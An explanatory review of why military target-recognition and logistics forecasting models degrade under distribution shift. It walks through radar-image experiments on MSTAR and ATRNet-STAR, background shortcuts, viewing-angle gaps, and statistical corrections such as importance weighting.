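# Why military target-recognition and logistics models fail when threats or data change, and how they are tested and monitored

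## What validation shows, and how conditions can change afterwards

Armed forces use automatic target recognition (ATR) software to label military objects in camera or radar images, for example as a type of tank. They use logistics forecasting models to predict what supplies units will need from records of past consumption, such as the number of brake drums a truck fleet will use over the next six months. Both kinds of model learn from past data, and developers test them on data held back from training. In service, the enemy, the terrain and the state of the networks may all differ from what those data recorded. Statisticians call a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use a distribution shift. The same model can score very well before such a shift and badly after it.

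### Building and testing a target recogniser

Much of the research on target recognition uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar on a moving platform that forms images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. *EMC2A-Net* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into detection, discrimination and classification. Roughly, the software finds spots that might be objects, separates possible targets from everything else, and then names the type. The classifier takes a small cut-out of the radar image, called a "chip", scores each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. An object that is not on the list still gets a label from the list, unless the developers have added a way for the classifier to decline.

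A modern classifier is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs labelled chips through the network, measures how wrong the answers are (the "loss") and adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the average loss. The developers keep two other sets of chips out of this process. They use the validation set to make choices, such as when to stop training, and the test set to get a final score. "Validation" is also the usual word for the whole check before use, which is what it means from here on.

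Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, followed this routine on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles released in the late 1990s by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA. The 3,671 training images were taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees, and the 3,203 test images at 15 degrees. Shaya set aside a tenth of the training images for validation, used the test set once per experiment, and reached an average accuracy of 99.1% over three training runs.

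The value of a test depends on how developers divide the data and who holds the test set. Two chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random split can put almost the same picture in both the training and test sets, and the test then partly measures memorisation. Shaya kept to the official splits for that reason. In Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that from 2017 bought commercial image-recognition software and trained it on military data, vendors supplied their own test results. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Maven team insisted on retesting every model with data the vendors had never had.

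### Building and testing a parts forecaster

Demand for spare parts is hard to forecast because most parts sit unused for months and then several are needed at once. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) uses a standard research dataset from the Royal Air Force that covers 5,000 aircraft parts over 84 months. Nine in ten of its monthly entries are zero.

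Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, lay out the usual chain from records to shelf, working with a commercial operator that supplies spare parts under contract. A forecasting method turns the demand history of a part into an expected monthly demand *m* and a measure of spread *s*. A stock rule then sets a target level:

stock = *m* × (*L* + *R*) + *z* × *s* × √(*L* + *R*)

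Here *L* is the time a new order takes to arrive, *R* is the interval between reviews, and *z* is a safety factor that rises with the level of service the planner wants. In the main set-up, *L* is six months and *R* is one month. For a part with a forecast of 2 a month, a spread of 2 and a 90% service target (*z* of about 1.28), the rule gives 14 plus a safety margin of about 7, or 21 parts. If all 21 are on the shelf when use triples to 6 a month, they run out after three and a half months, but an order placed on the first day of the increase takes six months to arrive. The safety margin was sized for the ordinary variation in the old records, not for a new level of use.

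Forecasters train a model on earlier records and test it on later ones. Chin and colleagues trained on the first 69 of their 81 months of records and tested on the last 12. Military models can use much more than past demand. Lee, Nam and Lee (2022), in *Tab2vox*, forecast demand for 2,290 types of part for a South Korean army truck from 52 variables, of which 13 describe the part, 23 its demand history and 16 the conditions in which the trucks operate, including terrain and climate. They used data from 2010 to 2018 to forecast demand in 2019.

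A good test score also depends on what the tester chose to measure. Across 38 forecasting methods, Chin and colleagues found that the ranking by forecast accuracy was negatively correlated (−0.555) with the ranking by completely filled customer orders. They attribute this to methods that over-predict in quiet months, which score worse on accuracy but leave more parts in stock, and an order fails if even one of its parts is missing. An air force that picks its forecasting method by accuracy alone may therefore pick one that grounds more aircraft, even if conditions have not changed.

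### What a test score is evidence of

Some notation makes the limits of a test score exact. Write *x* for the input (the radar chip, or the history of a part) and *y* for the correct answer. Let P be the distribution from which the training and test data come, that is, how often each combination of *x* and *y* occurs in them. Let Q be the same thing for the field. With *f* for the model, the expected error under each is

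R(P) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) × loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

R(Q) = Σ *q*(*x*, *y*) × loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where the sum runs over all combinations. A commander cares about R(Q). A test on held-back data estimates R(P).

More test data of the same sort do not close that gap. With 3,203 chips and 99.1% correct, the sampling error on the MSTAR score is about a third of a percentage point either way, or slightly more because neighbouring chips are not independent. Ten times as many chips from the same field at the same angle would shrink that margin but leave R(Q) just as unknown. The gap can be very large. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar set of 40 civilian vehicle types in several scenes. The network was right on 96.8% of held-back chips from the training scenes and 22.8% of chips from new scenes.

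The two errors are equal if P and Q are equal, and developers often assume that they are. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Testing on field data is a difficult way to avoid this assumption, because nobody can predict or collect beforehand the data a model will receive in use. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), who work for the US Navy, the Air Force and a contractor, make this point in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*.

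### Kinds of shift

P and Q can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies. In the table, *p*(*y* given *x*) is the probability of each answer once the input is known, and *p*(*x* given *y*) is the distribution of inputs within one class. The examples are invented.

| Shift | What differs between P and Q | Targeting | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but *q*(*y* given *x*) = *p*(*y* given *x*) | The radar looks at the same tank types from a steeper angle | More trucks serve on the coast, where sea wind corrodes parts; each coastal truck needs what coastal trucks always needed |
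| Prior shift | *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), but *q*(*x* given *y*) = *p*(*x* given *y*) | Real targets are 2% of the objects in view instead of half | A model flags failing engines by their vibration; failing engines vibrate as before, but more engines are failing |
| Concept shift | *q*(*y* given *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* given *x*) | An army captures enemy tanks and drives them itself, so the same picture no longer means an enemy | The same flying hours use up more parts, because the missions are rougher |
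| Unknown class | *q*(*y*) > 0 for a class with *p*(*y*) = 0 | The opponent fields a launcher that is in none of the training images | A new vehicle arrives, and its parts have no demand history |

Researchers classify these shifts differently. Hodge and colleagues count a new class as label shift, their name for prior shift, because the set of labels changes. It is better treated separately, because the calculation that corrects an ordinary prior shift does not help with a class that has no examples. Real changes also combine different kinds of shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) has a residual category for cases in which both conditional distributions change at once, which could easily happen in a war.

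Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If mission type is one of them, a move to rougher missions is a covariate shift, because rough missions become more common but each still needs the usual number of parts. If flying hours are the only input, the same move appears as a concept shift, because 1,000 hours now require a different number of parts. This matters for supply because most forecasting methods don't link demand for parts to the things that generate it, as *Forecasting* (2020) observes. A model that uses only past demand has no input that reflects the cause of a surge.

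### A prior shift worked through

Suppose a detector finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. In a test on 1,000 objects, half of them targets, it flags 450 targets and 25 other objects, so 450 of its 475 alarms are right, about 95%. In the field, where 20 objects in 1,000 are targets, the same detector with the same error rates flags 18 targets and 49 other objects, so 18 of its 67 alarms are right, about 27%.

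In general, if a share *t* of the objects are targets,

share of alarms that are right = 0.90 × *t* / (0.90 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*))

Precision is the share of alarms that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the model detects, here 90%. The National Academies list both among the measures for Project Maven. Under a prior shift, a change in how common targets are, recall stays the same from test to field but precision changes, so a precision figure means little without the share of targets in the test set. Overall accuracy is misleading here. It rises from 92.5% in the balanced test to 94.9% in the field because most objects are now easy non-targets, even though nearly three in four alarms are false.

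This kind of shift can be corrected if the new share of targets is known. *Shift Happens* describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to rescale the model's probabilities. Suppose the detector, trained on equal numbers of targets and other objects, gives an object a 95% probability of being a target, or odds of 19 to 1. In the field, where only 1 in 50 objects is a target, the starting odds are 1 to 49 rather than 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 19 to 49, or about 28%. The uncorrected 95% is poorly calibrated, meaning that it no longer matches how often the model is right. The correction fixes the stated probability but doesn't improve the detector's ability to tell targets from other objects. For 95% of its alarms to be right again while it still finds 90% of targets, the detector would have to flag about 0.1% of other objects instead of 5%.

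### Reweighting old data, and where it stops working

The Bayes correction is one case of a more general idea, importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Multiply and divide the field error by *p*(*x*, *y*):

R(Q) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) × [*q*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, *y*)] × loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

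The right-hand side is an average over the old data, with each example weighted by the ratio in brackets. Under covariate shift, the conditional parts cancel and the ratio is *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which developers can estimate from field inputs without knowing the correct answers. Under prior shift, the ratio is *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*).

Suppose a tenth of the old images show desert and the rest green country, and a recogniser gets 20% of the desert images wrong and 2% of the green ones. Its test error is 3.8%. In the field, 60% of the images are desert, so the expected error is 12.8%. The old test set gives the same figure if each image is weighted by the ratio of its terrain's share in the field to its share in the old images, which is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for desert and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for green country. Retraining with those weights also tends to improve the model on desert. The drawback is that a few old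 images then determine most of the result. If only one old image in a thousand showed desert, each would count 600 times. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that much of the existing theory either assumes the ratio has an upper limit or takes it as known.

Suppose a new launcher makes up a tenth of the objects in the field, and the other objects keep their relative proportions. The recogniser has no label for the launcher and gets every one wrong, so the true error is 0.9 × 12.8% + 10%, or 21.5%. The reweighted test set contains no launchers, so it gives an estimate of 0.9 × 12.8%, or 11.5%, which is lower than the estimate before the launcher appeared. For the launcher, *p* is zero, so the ratio *q*/*p* is undefined and the sum over old data leaves out that part of the field.

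Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted error equals the true error if the training data cover every kind of case that occurs in the field, and is always too low if they do not. The same problem arises when a familiar tank appears in terrain or at an angle that the old data lack, so even a covariate shift can be corrected only where the old and new inputs overlap. Their method adds a separate term for field cases outside the training data, computed from labelled field examples. For a launcher missing from the training data, someone would therefore have to collect images of it.

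Reweighting fails under concept shift for a different reason. If the same inputs arrive in the same proportions and only the right answers have changed, *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is 1 everywhere and the weights do nothing. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compare the two kinds of change in civilian software that sorts typed requests and declines to act when unsure. The target precision was 90%, meaning that the software should be right on 90% of the requests it served. When the share of requests it could not handle rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the software then served only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers changed instead, reweighting by inputs could not help. Fresh labels restored precision at a mild level of change by roughly halving the share of requests served. At twice that level, the recalibrated software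 declined every request.

Choosing the right weights also requires knowing which kind of shift has happened, and the field inputs may not show this. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. For example, field images might start to contain more tank-like shapes. If the cause is that there are more tanks (prior shift), each shape is more likely to be a tank than the old model's probabilities imply, but if the new area just has more shapes of that kind (covariate shift), the old probabilities still hold. The images look alike in both cases, so someone has to find out what the objects were.

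### Where the changes come from

The notation describes what has changed but not why. In military use, the cause may be that the opponent adapts, the setting differs, or the data flow breaks.

An adapting opponent is the hardest of these, because Q then depends on the model. Suppose a recogniser is right on 99% of tanks overall but on only 60% of tanks parked against a wall, and hardly any test tanks stood against walls. If conditions varied only with weather and chance, the weakness would rarely show in the field, but a crew that has noticed it will park against walls. Good average accuracy over P does not protect against an opponent who picks the worst cases on purpose. An opponent can also cause every kind of change in the table: new equipment is an unknown class, a field full of decoys lowers the share of real targets, and hiding a launcher in an ordinary lorry means that a picture of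 a lorry may now show a target.

A model can perform worse in new conditions even when no adversary is trying to defeat it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that recognisers trained under standard conditions often do worse when the depression angle, the target's configuration or the sensor setting changes, and that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the radar return. Forecasting models have the same problem. The National Academies describe a US Air Force model that combines lightning data, satellite images and numerical weather models to estimate what weather radar would show in regions without it. The model grew out of work for the US civil aviation authority, and its developers had to retune and retrain it for other parts of the world.

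When the data flow breaks, the records can be wrong even if the conditions they describe haven't changed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that expects Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit. Errors in supply records can be harder to notice. If a unit cannot report, its demand may be entered as zero, and where nine months in ten are zero anyway, another zero looks normal. A zero that used to mean nobody needed the part may now mean nobody could ask for it. The units that stop reporting may also be the ones using the most, in which case the data are missing not at random.

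### Why military data make this harder

Civilian developers face the same problems, but mostly without a determined opponent. They can also usually collect more data when a model starts to fail, which is difficult to do for weapons and wars.

Examples of enemy equipment are scarce. Yu and colleagues describe labelled radar images of targets as very scarce compared with ordinary photographs, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper behind the newer radar set, reports that researchers have struggled to build such collections. That set uses images of civilian vehicles instead. Simulated images are the usual substitute, but they differ from real ones, which introduces another shift. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles and tested them on real images of the same ten. The networks' average accuracy was between 11% and 26%. Adding heavy random noise to the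 simulated images during training raised that to between 73% and 92%, but the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking against real images, which they could not do for a vehicle that nobody on their side had imaged.

Secrecy further limits the supply of images. Armies hide their newest equipment for as long as they can, so the first good pictures of it may come from the battlefield. Security classification on the developers' own side also limits who can test a model and what data they can use, which helps explain why outside researchers still rely on images from the 1990s.

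The rarity of war limits supply models most. Lee and colleagues used truck data that begin in 2010, when the army's logistics information system started, and cover only peacetime. A model can learn from these records how coastal trucks differ from mountain trucks, but not how a month of fighting affects either, or which units stop reporting when the network goes down, because neither event is in the data. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety-critical datasets lack some cases because they are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, or happen too seldom, and all three reasons apply to war.

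## Recognising vehicles in radar images: the MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR experiments

More than half of the research on recognising targets in radar images still uses the MSTAR dataset, according to *ATRNet-STAR*. MSTAR's ten vehicles are two tanks (the T-62 and T-72), four armoured troop carriers and scout vehicles, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. They stood on flat grass while an aircraft imaged them from all sides, in steps of about one degree. Each image, called a chip, has the vehicle in the middle and is usually 128 pixels wide. The radar resolves details about 30 cm across.

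In the standard test, called "standard operating conditions", developers train on images taken at a 17-degree angle and test on images taken at 15 degrees, with the same vehicles on similar ground. Harder tests, called "extended operating conditions", commonly use steeper angles, other variants of a vehicle, added noise, lower resolution or blocked-out parts of the image. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

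Accuracy on the extended tests can be high, but none of the common ones moves the vehicles to different terrain. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained an ordinary network at 17 degrees and got 96.4% accuracy at 30 degrees, but the public data has only four of the vehicle types at that angle, which makes the choice easier. The same kind of network reached 90.9% on variants of the T-72 that were not in the training data.

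The National University of Defense Technology in China built ATRNet-STAR using a radar on a drone that flew 120 to 400 metres above 40 types of civilian vehicle. The vehicles stood in five scenes (a city, a factory site, sandy ground, bare soil and woodland), and the drone imaged them at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The radar used two frequency bands and four polarisations, which are combinations of the orientations of the transmitted and received waves. The dataset's headline total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya used the 97,375 image chips in one of those systems.

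The 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 lorries and 4 special vehicles are substitutes for military vehicles. The results can show how much accuracy a recogniser loses when the ground or the angle changes, but not how accurate it would be on tanks. Several of the cars are similar in size and shape, which makes the task harder than telling a tank from a bulldozer, but nobody camouflaged or deliberately hid the vehicles, which makes it easier.

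### How much of the score comes from the ground

A high score on held-back chips doesn't reveal which part of the chip the network used. Shaya investigated this by training separate networks on separate parts of the image, in four steps:

1. Centre a square on the vehicle, with the same size for every chip in a given test, so that the square cannot give away how big the vehicle is.
2. Make a "background-only" version of each chip by setting everything inside the square to zero.
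3. Make a "target-only" version by setting everything outside the square to zero.
4. Train and test a network on each version, and another on the position of the square alone, in case the placement of the vehicle in the chip gives away its type.

Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a general image-recognition network already trained on photographs, and trained it three times on each version. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for networks trained only on the two open scenes, sandy ground and bare soil.

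| Input | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, held-back chips from the training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Position of the square | not tested | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

To measure accuracy from the MSTAR background alone, Shaya blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. From this frame, the network identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.9%, when the blank square was only 64 by 64 pixels, so the information is spread through the ground and not just along the edge of the vehicle.

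A network can identify a tank in MSTAR images from the surrounding grass because of how the data was collected. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, explain that images of one vehicle type often share one background. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, identified one such cue by measuring how bright each vehicle is relative to the surrounding "clutter", the radar return from ground and plants. This ratio differs between vehicle types, and the pattern is nearly the same in the training and test images. A network can therefore learn to associate a certain brightness of grass with a certain vehicle. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it separates the classes in the training data but is not a property of the object. Training uses whatever cues lower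 the average loss, whether they come from the vehicle or the background.

ATRNet-STAR has several scenes, but its standard test has the same weakness, probably for a simpler reason. The test randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing, and counts the four polarisations of a single view as separate chips. About 97% of test chips (1 − 0.3³) will therefore have at least one near-duplicate in the training set, showing the same vehicle on the same spot from the same direction. Shaya capped the training set at a smaller size, which lowers this to about two-thirds if the selection was random. The ATRNet-STAR paper also reports that the vehicles were moved around in the city and factory scenes, which suggests that each vehicle stayed in one place in the other scenes, where a network could learn to identify it by its parking spot.

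Part of the 63.3% might come from the vehicles' shadows. At 15 degrees, a lorry 3 metres high casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long, or 75 to 90 pixels at this dataset's resolution. The blank square reaches only 40 pixels from the vehicle's centre, so part of the shadow stays visible. Heiligers and Huizing, cited by Shaya, reached 77% on MSTAR from shadows alone. However, a shadow's shape should partly carry over to new terrain, and background-only accuracy there was 6.9%, hardly better than the 5.2% from the position of the square, so most of the background signal seems to come from the ground.

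The background-only control measures how much a network could learn from the ground. A network trained on full chips may use the ground less than that, because the vehicle may be the easier cue when both are present. Two other experiments tested this directly and found that networks trained on MSTAR in the usual way rely heavily on the background. Li and colleagues took networks trained on full MSTAR chips and calculated how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter each contributed to the score for the right answer, averaging over the orders in which the regions can be added (a measure called the Shapley value). Clutter contributed between 27% and 50% across eight networks, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle. Peng and colleagues pasted MSTAR vehicles onto other real clutter from the same radar, and the accuracy of six networks fell by 48 to 73 percentage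 points from between 96% and 98%.

### What happens in a new scene

Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% in the official scene-change test of ATRNet-STAR, where the training chips come from the sandy and bare-soil scenes and the test chips come from the city, factory and woodland scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, with a gain in all three, although it had lowered accuracy on familiar scenes by about two points.

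The ground around a vehicle can help a network recognise it in one place and mislead the network in another. As an invented example, suppose a network adds up points for each vehicle type, and the radar return from a bus adds 3 points to "bus" and 2 to "van". In the training scene, the bus always stood on the same patch of sand, so the ground adds 2 points to "bus", which wins 5 to 2. In the city, the bus stands on a surface that resembles the patch where the van stood in training. The ground now adds 2 points to "van", which wins 4 to 3. With the ground blanked out, "bus" would win 3 to 2.

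The move to a new scene is a covariate shift, because the correct label for a given image of a vehicle has not changed. If we consider only the ground, it is a concept shift, because a surface that appeared with buses in training can now appear with any vehicle. Reweighting the training images wouldn't fix this, since none of them show a city or a forest.

The shortcut accounts for only part of the fall, because target-only chips still lost 64 points between the old and new scenes, compared with 74 for full chips. ATRNet-STAR describes some of the other causes. Buildings and roadside trees block the radar or cast shadows over a vehicle, and the echo from a nearby treetop can land on top of the vehicle in the image, an effect called layover. These effects change the vehicle's own radar return, so blanking the surroundings cannot undo them.

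Shaya's target-only chips also contain a lot of ground. The typical vehicle fits in a 45-by-45-pixel box, which is less than a third of the area of the 80-by-80 square that stayed visible. Some of the remaining 64-point loss may therefore also be due to the background, and a tighter outline might reduce the loss further. The experiment can't separate this from the effects of trees and buildings.

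The official baselines in ATRNet-STAR confirm that the fall is not limited to one network. Ten recognition methods tested on the same scene change had accuracies from 12.9% to 33.6%, a range that includes Shaya's 22.8%. Woodland was the worst scene for most of them, and five of the ten correctly identified fewer than 5% of its chips.

The methods also ranked differently on new scenes. The three that did best there had come fifth, seventh and ninth of ten in the standard test, where the leaders scored about 96%. An armed force that bought the recogniser with the best standard score would not have chosen any of these three.

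The networks lost most of their accuracy when the scene or the viewing angle changed, but much less when the radar's settings did. The best method still reached 89% when it was trained on one frequency band and tested on the other, and 85% when the polarisation changed.

Milligan's *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (2026), presented as work in progress, reports 93% accuracy on MSTAR and 41% on what it calls ATRNet-STAR. These results are weak as independent confirmation, and the 41% should not count as a measurement on ATRNet-STAR until Milligan clarifies what the test images were. The table for that result lists the T-72 and nine other military vehicles, none of which are in the Chinese dataset, and the paper cites a 2020 report from the US Air Force Research Laboratory as the dataset's source. The paper also describes testing the same trained network on both datasets,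 but the MSTAR table has seven classes and the other has ten, and a network with seven outputs cannot classify ten types. The paper's general argument, that centred vehicles on plain backgrounds make MSTAR too easy, agrees with the other studies.

### Does pretraining on radar images help?

ConvNeXt was trained on photographs before radar images, so it might represent radar returns from vehicles poorly. Researchers have hoped that a "foundation model" for radar would do better. Developers first train such a model on a large collection of images without labels, typically by hiding parts of each image and having the model fill them in. They then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set. *SARATR-X* (2024) describes such a model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and reports that it performs and generalises well across several radar datasets.

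Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X, a model pretrained on radar images, and repeated the controls. On full chips in the standard tests, SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1% accuracy on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. On background-only chips, it beat ConvNeXt by 6 points on MSTAR (79.2%) and 4 on ATRNet-STAR (67.5%). On new scenes, it reached 16.8% with the full chip and 26.1% when only the square around the vehicle was visible. The background therefore lowered accuracy on new scenes for this model too, and radar pretraining had not solved the problem.

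The experiment shows that SARATR-X can extract more information from background clutter than ConvNeXt can. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the background-only scores come from networks that never had a vehicle to use. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about the texture of terrain, but has not tested this.

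Shaya also warns against drawing strong conclusions from which of the two networks did better on new scenes. The official baselines show the reverse order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt, so the ranking depends on the training recipe. Shaya used one recipe for each network without searching for better settings. SARATR-X also required enlarging the chips from 128 to 224 pixels.

The official results allow a cleaner comparison because they include HiViT, the network design underlying SARATR-X, without the radar pretraining. In the standard test, HiViT scored 86.8% and SARATR-X 96.4%. On new scenes, they scored 15.8% and 19.5%. Radar pretraining thus seems to have helped in both tests, but it added fewer percentage points on new scenes, where improvement was most needed. These results cover only one model, and its pretraining collection is small compared with those used for models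 of ordinary photographs, so they can't rule out that a larger and more varied collection would do better.

### New viewing angles

The viewing angle can also differ from that in the training images, even when the vehicle and terrain are the same. Tactics alone can cause this. An aircraft at a height of 8 km views a vehicle 14 km away along the ground at about 30 degrees below the horizontal. If air defences force the aircraft to stay 30 km away at the same height, the angle falls to about 15 degrees. The vehicle's shadow roughly doubles in length, and different surfaces of the vehicle return the strongest echoes.

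Shaya measured the effect with ATRNet-STAR, using all 14 possible combinations of one, two or three training angles out of the four. Each network was trained at the chosen angles and tested at the others. Every network trained on 230 chips per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles. Otherwise, a network trained at three angles would have had three times as many images as one trained at a single angle, and any difference in results could have come from either the angles or the extra images.

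On held-back image chips from a single training angle, accuracy was between 83% and 89%. At other angles it averaged about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Random guessing would achieve 2.5%, so some of what the networks learned carried over to other angles, but even the smallest gap in the dataset reduced accuracy sharply.

The size of the gap is only a rough guide to the loss in accuracy. With a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% depending on the angles involved. Networks transferred well between 30 and 45 degrees, at 71% to 72% in either direction. The steepest angle, 60 degrees, was the hardest, and no network tested there got above 42%, even when trained on images from 45 degrees. A network trained at 45 degrees reached 47% when tested at 15 degrees, although that gap was twice as large. Shaya suggests that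 shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting surfaces change fastest at steep angles, but again did not test this.

Adding training angles did not help. With a gap of 15 degrees, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. This is mostly because the number of training chips was fixed, so each added angle left fewer chips from the others. A network trained on 230 chips per type, all from 30 degrees, scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Replacing half of them with chips from 15 degrees, a less useful angle, lowered accuracy to 63.9%. Replacing half with chips from 60 degrees instead, so that the training angles lay on both sides of the test angle, gave 71.3%, about the same as with 30 degrees alone.

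This finding applies to a force that can collect only a fixed number of images and must decide where to collect them. Adding an angle to the library is still valuable if it is closer to the one the aircraft will use, and the trade-off might disappear with plenty of data at every angle. Shaya did not test larger numbers of images or gaps below 15 degrees, so the experiment cannot show how closely spaced the angles in a library would have to be.

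For an official baseline, the dataset's creators trained a ConvNeXt network on all the 15-degree images, more than twice as many as Shaya used. It reached 63% at 30 degrees, 45% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees, compared with Shaya's 55%, 41% and 22%. The extra images seem to have helped at 30 and 45 degrees but not at 60, although the two studies also differed in their training recipes and exact test images.

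Recognition also depends on the direction from which the radar views the vehicle. When trained only on views from one sixth of the compass, the best method scored 29% on the rest. A developer can fill this gap by flying the radar around the vehicle, if the vehicle is available.

Because an aircraft knows its own viewing angle, Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This matters most where the library is uneven, since a vehicle type with no images at the current angle was recognised even less accurately when other types had them. No similar number is available for the ground. A system can record that it is over a forest, but developers would have to measure how differently the network processes forest and bare soil.

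### Twenty years of warnings

Schumacher and Rosenbach had already compared results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from the British company QinetiQ, whose images had off-centre vehicles and stronger background clutter, in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (2004). That paper and a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. As Shaya recounts, the researchers warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

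Later researchers found the same thing. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone and got more than 40% accuracy. Belloni and colleagues found that erasing the clutter from test images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Erasing the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. Both falls may be partly due to the blank areas, which were not in the network's training images. Shaya blanked the training images as well to limit this effect. In 2020, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf listed the background correlation among the dataset's main flaws. Better networks have not solved the problem. Shaya's small network, trained from scratch, got 62% from the 16-pixel frame of grass, and the modern one got 73%.

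Researchers kept using MSTAR because it was free, covered real military vehicles, and let them compare a new method with hundreds of old ones. But these comparisons favoured methods that used the grass around the vehicles as a shortcut, because such methods score higher on MSTAR than those that ignore the grass.

### Remedies, and whether anyone tried them on new ground

The most direct remedy is to cut the vehicle out of its background. Heiligers and Huizing did this on MSTAR using vehicle outlines and kept 97.2% accuracy, so the vehicle alone carries enough information for recognition. Such outlines are hard to get in the field. Peng and colleagues note that the precise outlines for MSTAR come from three-dimensional models of each vehicle type, and a user who knew which model to apply would not need the recogniser. Shaya's square is a cruder version that needs only the vehicle's location,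 and it brought the 8-point gain on new scenes. HDANet, the method with the best official result on those scenes (33.6%), learns to outline the vehicle as a side task during training. Both methods helped on new terrain but still misidentified about two in three vehicles.

Swapping backgrounds during training is meant to stop a network from using the ground as a cue. Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter around each MSTAR vehicle with a blank or random noise, and penalised the network when its internal description of the altered image differed from its description of the original. After this training, pasting in unfamiliar real clutter lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, compared with 48 to 73 before. The method removed the shortcut it targeted, but the new clutter came from the same radar and the same collection. The vehicle's pixels were also unchanged, so the test did not cover trees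 blocking the vehicle or walls reflecting onto it. When the researchers made the clutter brighter relative to the vehicle, three of the six improved networks still lost 18 to 22 points. They did not test the method on new scenes.

Dong and colleagues tried "causal regularisation", which treats the background as a confounder, something that affects the network's answer without being a cause of the right one. A second network learns to strengthen some of the first network's features and weaken others, with the aim of keeping those that belong to the vehicle. One standard network's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 98.6% in the usual MSTAR test, from 96.4% to 98.4% at 30 degrees, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on the T-72 variants. These gains don't show that the method suppressed the background, because all the test images had MSTAR's own backgrounds and the second network adds a lot of capacity, which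 could raise accuracy by itself. A test with swapped clutter would have been more informative, and a test on new scenes even more so.

Adjusting the brightness of the clutter also solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues randomised the ratio of vehicle to clutter brightness so that it no longer differed between vehicle types. The clutter then contributed less to the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used its texture.

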